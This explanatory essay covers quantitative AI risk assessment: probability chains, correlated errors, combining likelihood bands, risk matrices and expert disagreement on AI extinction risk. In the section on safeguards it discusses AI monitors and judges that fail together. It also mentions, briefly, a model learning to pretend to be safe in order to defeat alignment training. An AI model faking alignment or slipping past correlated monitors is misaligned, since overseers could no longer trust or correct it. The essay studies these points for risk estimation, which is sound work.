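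In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates existential risks over the next century, including about 1 in 10 from AI that is not aligned with human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet impact. Ord warns that readers should trust only the order of magnitude, as each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. His "1 in 10" therefore covers roughly 1 in 30 to 3 in 10, which is about a tenfold band. Comparing AI with asteroids, which are five orders of magnitude apart, is much more reliable than comparing AI with engineered pandemics, because the ranges for those two overlap.

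### Objections to multiplying factors

A long chain can make an estimate too low, because people rarely give a step 99% even when they have little reason to doubt it. If an assessor gives 90% to each of ten steps that are all practically certain, she gets 35% for a result that should be close to 100%. Carlsmith acknowledges this bias and tried a shorter version of his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original result, though he admits that he was already used to thinking about six premises. A short chain can also mislead, because a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to happen. The best check is to estimate the risk with both a short chain and a long one, preferably using different people, and investigate any large gap.

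The factors may also depend on each other. If attacks succeed more often, more groups will attempt them, but Murray and colleagues do not model that link. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. Estimating each step assuming the earlier ones have happened solves part of the problem, but people find it hard to imagine fully what else would then be true.

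An assessor's errors can be linked as well. If she overestimates how well power companies protect their networks, her figures for both the chance of success and the damage will be too low. Suppose the errors in the cyber example have a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of factors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always move together. The 90% range then widens from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 3.3, and the mean rises from 0.003 to about 0.013 events a year. The median stays at 0.0009. An assessor who isn't sure that her factors are independent should report a wider range than the basic formula gives.

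A chain also leaves out routes that nobody thought of. Carlsmith treats his product as a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Engineers sometimes include a "leak" term, an allowance for causes missing from the model, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. An assessor could base an allowance on history by checking how many of the past decade's costly cyberattacks would have fitted a scenario written a year earlier. If only half would have, she might double her total. This method is crude and can't account for a kind of attack that only AI makes possible, but it is easier to defend than an allowance of zero.

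The most serious doubt is whether experts are better at estimating the parts than the whole. A security expert may have a reasonable sense of next year's ransomware losses but little idea how solving a certain benchmark task would change an attacker's chance of moving through a company's network. In an overall estimate, she can also allow for factors missing from the chain, such as companies improving their defences after heavy losses. Murray and colleagues accept that splitting a question too finely can make the answer worse, because experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps. But two experts asked only for a total may also imagine different attacks, and no one could tell from their answers.

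No one has yet shown whether asking experts for an overall figure or building one from a chain of steps is more accurate for AI risk. Records of AI-related harm are too sparse to test most of these models, although Murray and colleagues suggest reviewing a model's estimates if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but losses stay flat. Until there is better evidence, an assessor can ask experts for an overall figure before they see the chain, then compare it with the chain's result. If the two differ by more than a factor of ten, either the chain is missing something the experts know about, or the experts have not thought through what their overall figure implies.

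## Assigning a band and combining several

The cyber estimate is a spread of possible rates, and an assessor who has to enter one rating must decide which part of the spread to use. Her median is 0.0009 attacks a year, her mean is about 0.003, and her 90% range runs from 0.00007 to 0.012. That range touches four tenfold bands, and three common rules each select a different one. (At rates this low, the number of attacks per year is practically the same as the chance of an attack in a year.)

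| Band, per year | Share of her belief | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8% | None, unless she reports every band in the range |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 45% | Median |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 41% | Mean |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 6% | 95th percentile |

### Which rule for which purpose

The median works well for comparing different assessors' estimates, because two people who agree on the centre of an estimate but not on its extremes will choose the same band. It is also more stable than the mean, which rises when an assessor widens the ranges of her factors.

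The mean suits expected losses and forecasts that will be scored. An assessor who is unsure of the rate should estimate the chance of an attack next year by averaging the possible rates, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is.

An upper percentile suits decisions in which underestimating a risk would do more harm than overestimating it, such as whether to release a model. If she uses the 95th percentile, she accepts a 5% chance that the true rate is higher. She has to state which percentile she used, because the 90th is 0.0067, one band lower. She should apply it only once, to the final result. If she entered the 95th percentile for all five factors, the product would be 0.28, and by her own estimates the chance of a rate that high is about 1 in 8,500.

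Reporting every band suits expert readers, who can apply their own rule for combining them if the assessor also says how much belief she gives each band. Without that information, a range such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10" reflects the assessor's uncertainty but is almost useless for ranking risks.

Wisakanto and colleagues add a rule for teams to guard against underestimation. Assessors rate a scenario separately, then discuss large differences, and the team keeps the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. If estimates scatter at random, the highest of three is on average at the 75th percentile of their distribution, and the highest of nine is at the 90th. A larger team will therefore tend to give a higher rating on the same evidence.

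### Adding up scenarios

Suppose an AI system has fifty separate risks, each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. Adding the lower edges and then the upper edges puts the chance that at least one happens at about 0.5% to 5% a year. If each risk is at the geometric middle of its band, the total is about 1.6%, which is two bands above the individual risks.

The low end of that range assumes that all fifty risks are at the bottom of the band, and the high end assumes that they are all at the top. If the risks were scattered independently across the band, the total would probably be between 1.7% and 2.2%. But a team that overestimates companies' ability to detect intruders will underestimate the risk of many of the fifty scenarios at once, so the wider range is safer.

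Links between the events can't raise the chance of at least one above the sum of their individual chances. If the events tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than it would be for independent events, as *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves for errors in the successive steps of an AI agent. In the extreme case, all fifty have the same trigger, and the chance of at least one is no higher than the chance of a single one. But if that trigger occurred, the harm would be much worse, because all fifty events would happen in the same year. The expected number of events is the same whether they are independent or share a trigger.

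Assessors should add means, not medians, because the sum of the means is the expected number of events a year. For fifty risks with the same spread as the cyber estimate, the means add up to 0.15. The medians add up to 0.045, which understates the expected number by a factor of more than three.

PRA for AI's report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios rather than a total, so that low ratings can't dilute a high one. A system with fifty scenarios at that level therefore gets the same headline rating as a system with one. The workbook also counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, so a careful reader can estimate the total.

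### Adding up years

If the chance of an event is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in thirty years is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰. A yearly risk between 0.1% and 1% becomes about 3% to 26% over thirty years, so a risk rated low for one year can be rated higher over a longer period.

The formula also assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, which is doubtful for AI. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every year as models improve, the total risk after seven years is about 12%, compared with 0.7% if the yearly risk had stayed at 0.1%.

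The formula can also overstate a risk. Suppose the 1% is the chance that a system has a hidden flaw, and that any such flaw would cause the harm within a year. The chance of harm over thirty years is then also 1%, because a system that gets through the first year safely doesn't have the flaw. An assessor who converts a yearly band into a longer one should therefore say whether the danger returns each year or depends on a single unknown fact.

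### Combining safeguards

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that when failures are positively correlated, such as when they share a cause, assuming independence overstates the chance that at least one part fails but understates the chance that all the backups fail together.

Suppose a dangerous request has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or 1 in 1,000. This is the multiplication that engineers use in layer of protection analysis. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three at once:

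- The shared cause occurs 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time.
- The rest of the time, each safeguard fails with probability (0.1 − 0.01) ÷ 0.99, or about 0.091.
- The chance that all three fail is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³, or about 0.0107.

That is roughly 1 in 100, which is ten times the figure for independent failures and one band higher. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. If the shared cause accounted for a hundredth of failures instead of a tenth, the joint probability would fall to about 1 in 500.

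Reliability engineers call the shared portion the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a typical range of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values for parts with the same design, environment or maintenance. The tenth in this example is at the top of the range for well-designed equipment.

The more safeguards are combined, the more the estimate depends on whether their failures are independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they are independent and 1 in 10 if they always fail together, a difference of nine orders of magnitude.

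### Why AI safeguards often fail together

The input filters and output monitors around an AI model are often AI models themselves. If they share a base model or have similar training data, a request that misleads one is likely to mislead the others.

Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even across companies, so upgrading every safeguard to a better model could make their errors more alike.

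A safeguard fails when it is wrong at the same time as the others, whether or not it makes the same mistake. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tests this more directly. All nine AI judges in its panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the formula for how many independent reviewers such a panel is worth:

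effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

Choosing dissimilar models somewhat reduces the errors they share. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models generate text. The most dissimilar pairs still agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

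Training methods can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai checked whether each of seven conditions could defeat each of seven methods for making models safe. By their analysis, five of the conditions could defeat three methods that fit easily into current practice: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. One of those five conditions is that a model learns early on to pretend to be safe. Their analysis is theoretical and they call it exploratory, so it shows where to look for shared causes of failure but not how often they occur.

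Errors don't always coincide. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official web pages and list the hazards of chemicals, then took a majority vote. On the harder chemicals, the two weaker models failed in 10% and 43% of runs. If their failures were independent, both would fail in about three of 70 runs, but the vote failed only once. Nine chemicals are too few to generalise from, but the result is a reason to measure dependence instead of assuming that errors coincide.

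A developer can test whether safeguards fail independently by sending the same attacks to all of them, even after one has blocked them. If each of three safeguards misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, about one attack should get past all three if their failures are independent. Ten would suggest a joint failure rate of 1 in 100. The result holds only for the kinds of attack in the test, and real attackers will look for attacks that beat every safeguard. A human reviewer would add variety but may still miss the same hard cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander recall an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

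### Calculating with limits instead of guesses

Interval arithmetic is the formal way to combine ranges. The analyst gives each quantity a lower and an upper limit, then calculates the lowest and highest possible results. If the true inputs are within their limits and the formula is right, the true answer must lie between those two results.

That guarantee holds only if the limits contain the true value. A band chosen by the median often doesn't contain it. In the cyber example, the assessor sees only a 45% chance that the true value lies in the band. She can still combine such bands, but the result is a rough summary rather than a guaranteed range.

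One reason results widen quickly is that the method allows every input to be at the same extreme at once, so a product of five tenfold ranges spans five orders of magnitude. The cyber estimate's 90% range spans only 2.2 orders of magnitude, because it treats that coincidence as very unlikely.

Second, simple interval arithmetic treats a quantity that appears twice as if it could have two different values. Suppose an attack has a yearly chance of 0.1% to 1% without AI and exactly three times that with AI. Dividing the second range, 0.3% to 3%, by the first gives an uplift of 0.3 to 30, even though the assessor set it at 3.

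Third, the analyst may not know how the inputs are linked. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, the chance that all three fail together could be anything from 0 to 1 in 10, so without evidence about dependence the analyst can only be sure that three safeguards are no worse than one.

Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, show how assumptions about the links between component failures affect the estimated failure probability of a pressure tank with six components. If the failures are independent, the probability is between 2.95 and 4.05 in 100,000. If the links are unknown, it is between 2.5 and 19 in 100,000, so the tank may or may not meet a limit of 1 in 10,000.

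Probability bounds analysis combines intervals with probability distributions. For an uncertain quantity, the analyst draws two curves that enclose every curve consistent with the evidence. The pair is called a probability box, or p-box. Suppose the cyber assessor can't defend a median of exactly 0.0009, only one somewhere between 0.0003 and 0.003. If the spread around the median stays the same, the chance that the true rate is above 1 in 100 a year is between about 1% and 22%. Her single curve gave 6% and didn't show how much that figure depended on the median.

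The method can also allow for unknown links between inputs, though many applications don't use it that way. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, observes that analysts commonly assume that inputs are independent and rarely question this. In his example of testing imported animals for disease, ignoring or simplifying the links made the range of plausible outcomes too narrow.

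Wide bounds are still useful. If even the worst result is acceptable, the analyst doesn't need to settle the question of dependence. Otherwise, the analyst can add one assumption at a time and see which ones change the conclusion.

### Signs of a badly assigned band

A reviewer can spot most bad assignments without redoing the estimate:

- The assessor doesn't state her rule. The cyber estimate could go into any of three bands, so a rating can rise or fall between two reports because someone switched from the median to the mean.
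- Every rating is in the middle of the scale. The risks may really be alike, but the assessors may also be avoiding the ends. The reviewer can ask which two risks they consider furthest apart, and by what factor. If the answer is 1,000, those two ratings should be three tenfold bands apart.
- The assessor has split a risk until each part looks small. A risk of 2% a year divided into fifty equal scenarios becomes fifty risks of 1 in 2,500, each two bands lower than the whole. The reviewer should ask for the total.
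- An estimate is just under an edge. The cyber median is one of these, since 12 hacking groups instead of 10 would raise it to 0.00108 and move it up a band. The assessor should give the number beside the band and say what would push it over. By chance, about one estimate in ten should be in the top tenth of a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale. If six out of twenty are there, and the next band would bring stricter requirements, the assessors may have worked backwards from the rating they wanted.

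## Crossing likelihood bands with severity bands

A yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for an event that closes one office but intolerable for one that kills a million people. Assessors therefore rate severity too, and many combine the two ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories along one side, severity categories along the other, and a colour, word or score in each cell. Ziosi and colleagues list such grids among the common techniques for combining qualitative ratings.

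The designer fills in the matrix's cells before anyone rates a risk. The assessor then picks a row and a column and reads off the result. For example, the *Threshold assessment* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gives officials a matrix for proposed uses of AI. A "possible" harm is rated "medium" if its consequences are "moderate" and "high" if they are "major". In the oil and gas industry, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, a green cell usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow means "reduce if possible", and red means the company must act.

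Most of these methods assume that the colour represents expected loss, the probability of the event multiplied by the harm it would do. A 1 in 100 chance of 50 deaths is an expected loss of 0.5 deaths.

### What Cox proved

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined how well colours can track expected loss. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains his three conditions for a green, yellow and red matrix whose axes both run evenly from 0 to 1:

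- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a small rise in likelihood and severity can't take a risk straight from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks with equal expected losses get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because lines of equal expected loss are curves and the edges of cells are straight, so Cox enforces it only for red and green.

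These conditions rule out nearly every colouring. The bottom row includes probabilities down to zero, so each of its cells contains risks with almost no expected loss and cannot be red. The same is true of the left column, where severity goes down to zero. A 3×3 matrix has only one permitted colouring: the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three are yellow. A 4×4 matrix also has only one, with four red cells in the top right corner. Its bottom row covers probabilities from 0 to 25%, so a 20% chance of the worst possible outcome is rated green.

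Even a matrix that meets the conditions can't rank many pairs of risks. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs, for example less than 10%. The share depends on the matrix and on the mix of risks. Suppose likelihood and severity are independent and spread evenly along their axes. The permitted 3×3 colouring then guarantees the right order only when one risk is red and the other green, which happens 2 × 1/9 × 5/9 = 12% of the time. For the 4×4 version, it happens 22% of the time.

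### Worse than tossing a coin

Two hypothetical risks are enough to show a ranking error in a 2×2 matrix that splits each axis at 0.5. The matrix rates a risk "low" if its likelihood and severity are both below 0.5, "high" if both are above it, and "medium" otherwise.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |

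The matrix puts B first, although A's expected loss is nearly four times as large.

Such errors become systematic when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse events tend to be rarer. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes an example from Cox in which the probability equals a constant minus the severity. If the constant is 0.75, A and B both fit the pattern. Risks in the low cell then have severities from 0.25 to 0.5 and expected losses between 0.125 and 0.141, while every medium risk has an expected loss below 0.125. Whenever two risks get different ratings, the matrix ranks them in the wrong order, which is worse than ranking them at random.

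Frequency and severity are often negatively correlated, partly because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread, where the rank correlation was −0.81. No infection rated medium was a smaller risk than one rated low. They produced a reversal only by adding points from a curve fitted to the data. One of these points had a risk of 0.21 and was rated medium, while a common virus with a risk of 3 was rated low. The problem was limited in practice here, perhaps because their matrix had logarithmic scales. But the "low" category still contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

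Established standards can produce reversals too. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example, which uses an older version of the US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, so their ratings depend on the size of each leak. The first machine is rated "medium" and the second "high", although the first loses more fuel, at 52.5 pounds a week.

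### How design choices change the ranking

Many matrices use scores instead of colours, which adds ways to go wrong. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2013), Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that each recommended matrices and demonstrated one. According to SPE's summary, 25 of the papers gave worse risks higher scores and five gave them lower ones. The choice of direction can change which risk ranks first.

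When likelihood and severity scores are multiplied, the ranking of two risks can depend on whether high or low scores mean worse. Suppose one risk scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity on five-point scales, and another scores 3 and 2. The products are 5 and 6, so the second risk ranks higher. If both scales are reversed so that 1 is the worst score, the ratings become 1 and 5 for the first risk and 3 and 4 for the second. The products are then 5 and 12, and the first risk ranks higher because lower is now worse. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example of the same effect from Bratvold, in which "severe losses" took priority over preventing a blowout until he reversed the scoring.

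Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also varied the category widths and found that small changes could reorder the risks substantially. No standard sets the boundaries, so many companies use the ranges in their own manuals.

One AI provider's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability". This can create the problem Krisper objects to in a similar engineering formula, where a good detection score can greatly reduce the total without reducing the hazard. If detection allows someone to stop the harm, it lowers the probability or the severity, and the assessor should count it there.

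Adding the scores in the two-risk example, instead of multiplying them, ranks the first risk higher in both directions. Adding is also mathematically correct if each score stands for a tenfold band.

### Logarithmic axes

Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends putting both axes on logarithmic scales. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms:

log(expected loss) = log(likelihood) + log(severity)

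Lines of equal expected loss therefore become straight diagonals. An event that is ten times less likely but ten times worse has the same expected loss. A designer can number the tenfold bands on each axis, add the two numbers, and give every cell with the same total the same rating. Car makers do something similar under the safety standard ISO 26262. They add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, which Krisper describes as logarithmic, and the total determines how strict the development process must be.

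This solves or reduces several of Cox's problems. Rare events no longer share one row, so the matrix can separate risks that differ by many orders of magnitude. As long as the lowest likelihood band has a floor above zero, the bottom row no longer has to be green, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing billions can be red. Negative correlation is also less of a problem. When rarer events are proportionately worse, they lie along a diagonal and get similar ratings, which is roughly right. The matrix then gives little indication of which matters most, but it doesn't systematically reverse their order. Vatanpour and colleagues quote Levine's own verdict that, for negatively correlated hazards, matrices are "often uninformative and occasionally misleading".

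Some ranking errors remain, because a cell that spans a factor of ten in both likelihood and severity covers a hundredfold range of expected loss. For example, a 1 in 90 chance of 12 deaths scores one point more than a 1 in 110 chance of 90 deaths. Both death tolls are in the 10-to-100 band, but the 1 in 90 probability is just inside the next higher likelihood band. The expected loss is 0.13 deaths for the higher-scoring risk and 0.82 for the other.

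These errors are limited in size. If the bands are tenfold on both axes and the assessor chose the correct ones, a risk can be at most ten times as large as another scored one point higher, and risks whose scores differ by two or more are always in the right order. If risks are spread evenly within their cells on the logarithmic scale, two risks with neighbouring scores are in the wrong order about 1 time in 24.

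Logarithmic axes don't reduce uncertainty in the inputs. An assessor whose estimate covers three likelihood bands and two severity bands could choose any of six cells. Logarithmic axes also don't resolve Cox's objection that ratings can't show where to spend money, since that depends partly on what each safeguard costs and how much it reduces the risk.

### Testing the PRA for AI table

PRA for AI crosses its nine likelihood levels with six harm severity levels (HSLs) to get a risk level from 0 to 9. The table below is from version 3 of the paper.

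| Likelihood | HSL-1: 1+ deaths | HSL-2: 20+ | HSL-3: 700+ | HSL-4: 40,000+ | HSL-5: 3.5 million+ | HSL-6: 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| LL-1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
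| LL-0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most likelihood levels span a factor of ten, but the severity levels are wider and grow with harm, from a factor of 20 at HSL-1 to about 143 at HSL-5. To reflect how harm can cascade through society, the designers derived the severity boundaries by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55 and so on) and rounding.

Five cells have a rating of 7. Multiplying the lower edges of a cell's two bands gives its lowest expected number of deaths, and multiplying the upper edges gives its highest. For HSL-6, the upper edge is the world's population, about 8 billion.

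| Cell | Lowest expected deaths | Highest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| LL-8, HSL-3 | 1/10 × 700 = 70 | 1 × 40,000 = 40,000 |
| LL-7, HSL-4 | 1/100 × 40,000 = 400 | 1/10 × 3.5 million = 350,000 |
| LL-6, HSL-5 | 1/1,000 × 3.5 million = 3,500 | 1/100 × 500 million = 5 million |
| LL-4, HSL-6 | 1/100,000 × 500 million = 5,000 | 1/10,000 × 8 billion = 800,000 |
| LL-3, HSL-6 | 1/1,000,000 × 500 million = 500 | 1/100,000 × 8 billion = 80,000 |

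A rating of 7 can therefore mean anything from 70 to 5 million expected deaths, a factor of about 71,000.

Part of this spread could be deliberate. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that a risk rating also depends on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. Many people would consider one disaster that kills a billion worse than a million accidents that kill a thousand each, because society might not recover from the disaster. A designer can make this preference explicit by rating risks as probability × deathsᵃ, with a above 1. If a is 1.2, a thousand times as many deaths counts as about 4,000 times as bad. On logarithmic axes, the lines of equal rating stay straight but change slope.

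The PRA for AI table does this in some places and the reverse in others. Moving from the middle of LL-8, HSL-3 to the middle of LL-6, HSL-5 makes the event 100 times less likely and about 7,900 times deadlier, yet the rating stays at 7. An event with 7,900 times as many deaths therefore counts as only 100 times as bad, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. Moving on to the middle of LL-3, HSL-6 makes the event 1,000 times less likely and about 48 times deadlier. The rating is still 7, which implies an exponent of about 1.8. Worse outcomes also get extra weight outside the HSL-6 column. LL-4, HSL-3 and LL-1, HSL-4 are both rated 3, although the second is 1,000 times less likely and only about 71 times deadlier, which implies an exponent of about 1.6.

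The table can also rank two risks in the wrong order, whether we compare expected deaths or give extra weight to catastrophes. A 1 in 5 chance of 1,000 deaths gets a 7. A 1 in 2,000 chance of 100 million deaths gets a 6, although it has 250 times the expected deaths and the disaster would be far worse.

The severity definitions also contain slips. HSL-4 starts at 12 million people out of work for a year or more, but HSL-5 starts at 15,000. An event that costs 20,000 people their jobs therefore meets the threshold for HSL-5, although it otherwise belongs in HSL-2. At LL-6, rating it HSL-5 instead of HSL-2 raises the risk rating from 4 to 7. The lower levels use a ratio of about 300 lost jobs per death, which would put the HSL-5 threshold at roughly a billion lost jobs. The $40 billion threshold for HSL-4 also looks ten times too low, because the levels on either side use $10 million per death.

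### The last severity column

HSL-6 covers both a war that kills 500 million people and the extinction of humanity. The death tolls differ by a factor of only 16, but more than 7 billion people would survive the war and could rebuild, while extinction would also rule out all future generations. A reader who sees only "HSL-6" can't tell which outcome the assessor meant.

Other scales have wider top categories. MIT FutureTech's severity scale for AI risks puts "more than a million deaths" and an existential threat to humanity in the same level, an 8,000-fold range in deaths alone. In SPE's example, a company whose top category starts at $20 million would treat a $20 million loss the same as a $50 billion one. For AI, a separate column for extinction or permanent collapse would fix the worst of this problem. The evidence for placing a risk there would be thin, but the assessor would at least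 have to make the claim explicitly.

A single cell also hides uncertainty about severity. MIT FutureTech asked experts to divide 100 points among five severity levels for each risk instead of choosing one. Suppose an expert gives 90 points to the level for 1 to 99 casualties, 9 to lower levels and 1 to the top level. Even if every casualty in the 1 to 99 level dies, that level contributes at most about 89 expected deaths, while the single point on the top level contributes at least 10,000. An assessor who recorded only the most likely severity would miss nearly all of the expected harm. Weather forecasters face a related problem. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) propose a framework that bases warnings on probabilistic forecasts of severity. They also want an objective way to evaluate such warnings, which existing matrices lack.

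### Using a matrix without relying on its colours

Defenders of risk matrices mostly value them for helping to structure discussions. Talbot (2018) credits them with keeping risk workshops on track, making priorities more consistent and directing decision makers to the highest risks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which risks to treat first and which can wait. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep the matrix, provided that its output only informs decisions.

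Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices and would replace them with fully quantitative methods. A guest article published by Wolters Kluwer objects that people spend time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 when they could be mapping accident scenarios and checking critical safeguards. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

Screening is the easiest use of a matrix to defend. On a logarithmic matrix with tenfold bands, a team can reasonably deal with a risk that scores 9 before one that scores 5, because only a serious mistake in the inputs could reverse their order. It has much less reason to put a 7 before a 6. It also shouldn't discard all the low-scoring risks without adding them up, since fifty small risks can amount to a large one. Colour is another hazard. The Winton Centre found that it biased people towards moving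 risks from one colour to another.

Anyone who publishes a matrix rating should therefore include the two bands behind it, with their numeric edges and the period they cover. Under PRA for AI, the expected deaths for two scenarios rated 7 can differ by a factor of up to 71,000. Giving the bands as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 over five years, with 3.5 million to 500 million deaths" reduces that factor to about 1,400 and lets readers who care more about catastrophes apply their own weighting. The framework's log already records both levels for every scenario, so publishing them would take little extra work.

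## When experts differ by orders of magnitude

For the worst AI risks, experts who have read the same material often choose likelihood bands that are far apart. A team whose members disagree can publish a single band only if it has a rule for combining their answers, which statisticians call pooling. The choice of rule can move the published result by two bands without any new evidence.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

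The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, bringing together superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and other threats. Participants received background material, wrote out their reasons and debated in teams. They could earn money by persuading others and were also rewarded for understanding what other participants thought. Ezra Karger, the tournament's lead author, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the questions covered both human extinction and catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

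The median estimates for extinction caused by AI were:

| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts | AI experts' median is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The two groups' medians for 2100 fall in neighbouring tenfold bands, but estimates within each group differed much more. In the tournament's raw data, the 88 superforecasters' nonzero estimates for 2100 span about eleven orders of magnitude. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, with two far below that. Their answers for 2030 span roughly ten orders of magnitude, so they were no closer to agreement over the shorter period.

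Some participants answered exactly zero, which cannot be plotted on a logarithmic scale. Of 163 superforecasters and experts who estimated the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, seven gave zero, and six of those were superforecasters. Leaving the zeros out makes the group look more united and more worried than it was. Replacing them with a tiny number, such as 1 in a quadrillion, makes the result depend partly on which number the analyst chose. Medians and quartiles avoid the problem because they depend only on the order of the answers. Even without the zeros, the middle 90% of answers ran from about 1 in a million to 37%, a range of more than five orders of magnitude.

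Who took part also affected the medians. About 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetings, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A differently recruited panel of experts might have given a different median, though neither fact shows which group was right.

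### Why the two sides disagreed

In April and May 2023, the institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the result. The organisers recruited 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They asked both groups how likely it was that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

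The groups had eight weeks to read, write and talk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change came from outside the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

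Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

They differed much more about what would happen next. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to extinction, thought it would stay hard to kill everyone, and had more faith in society's response. The two groups also began from different assumptions, which underlay these disagreements. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival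 of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

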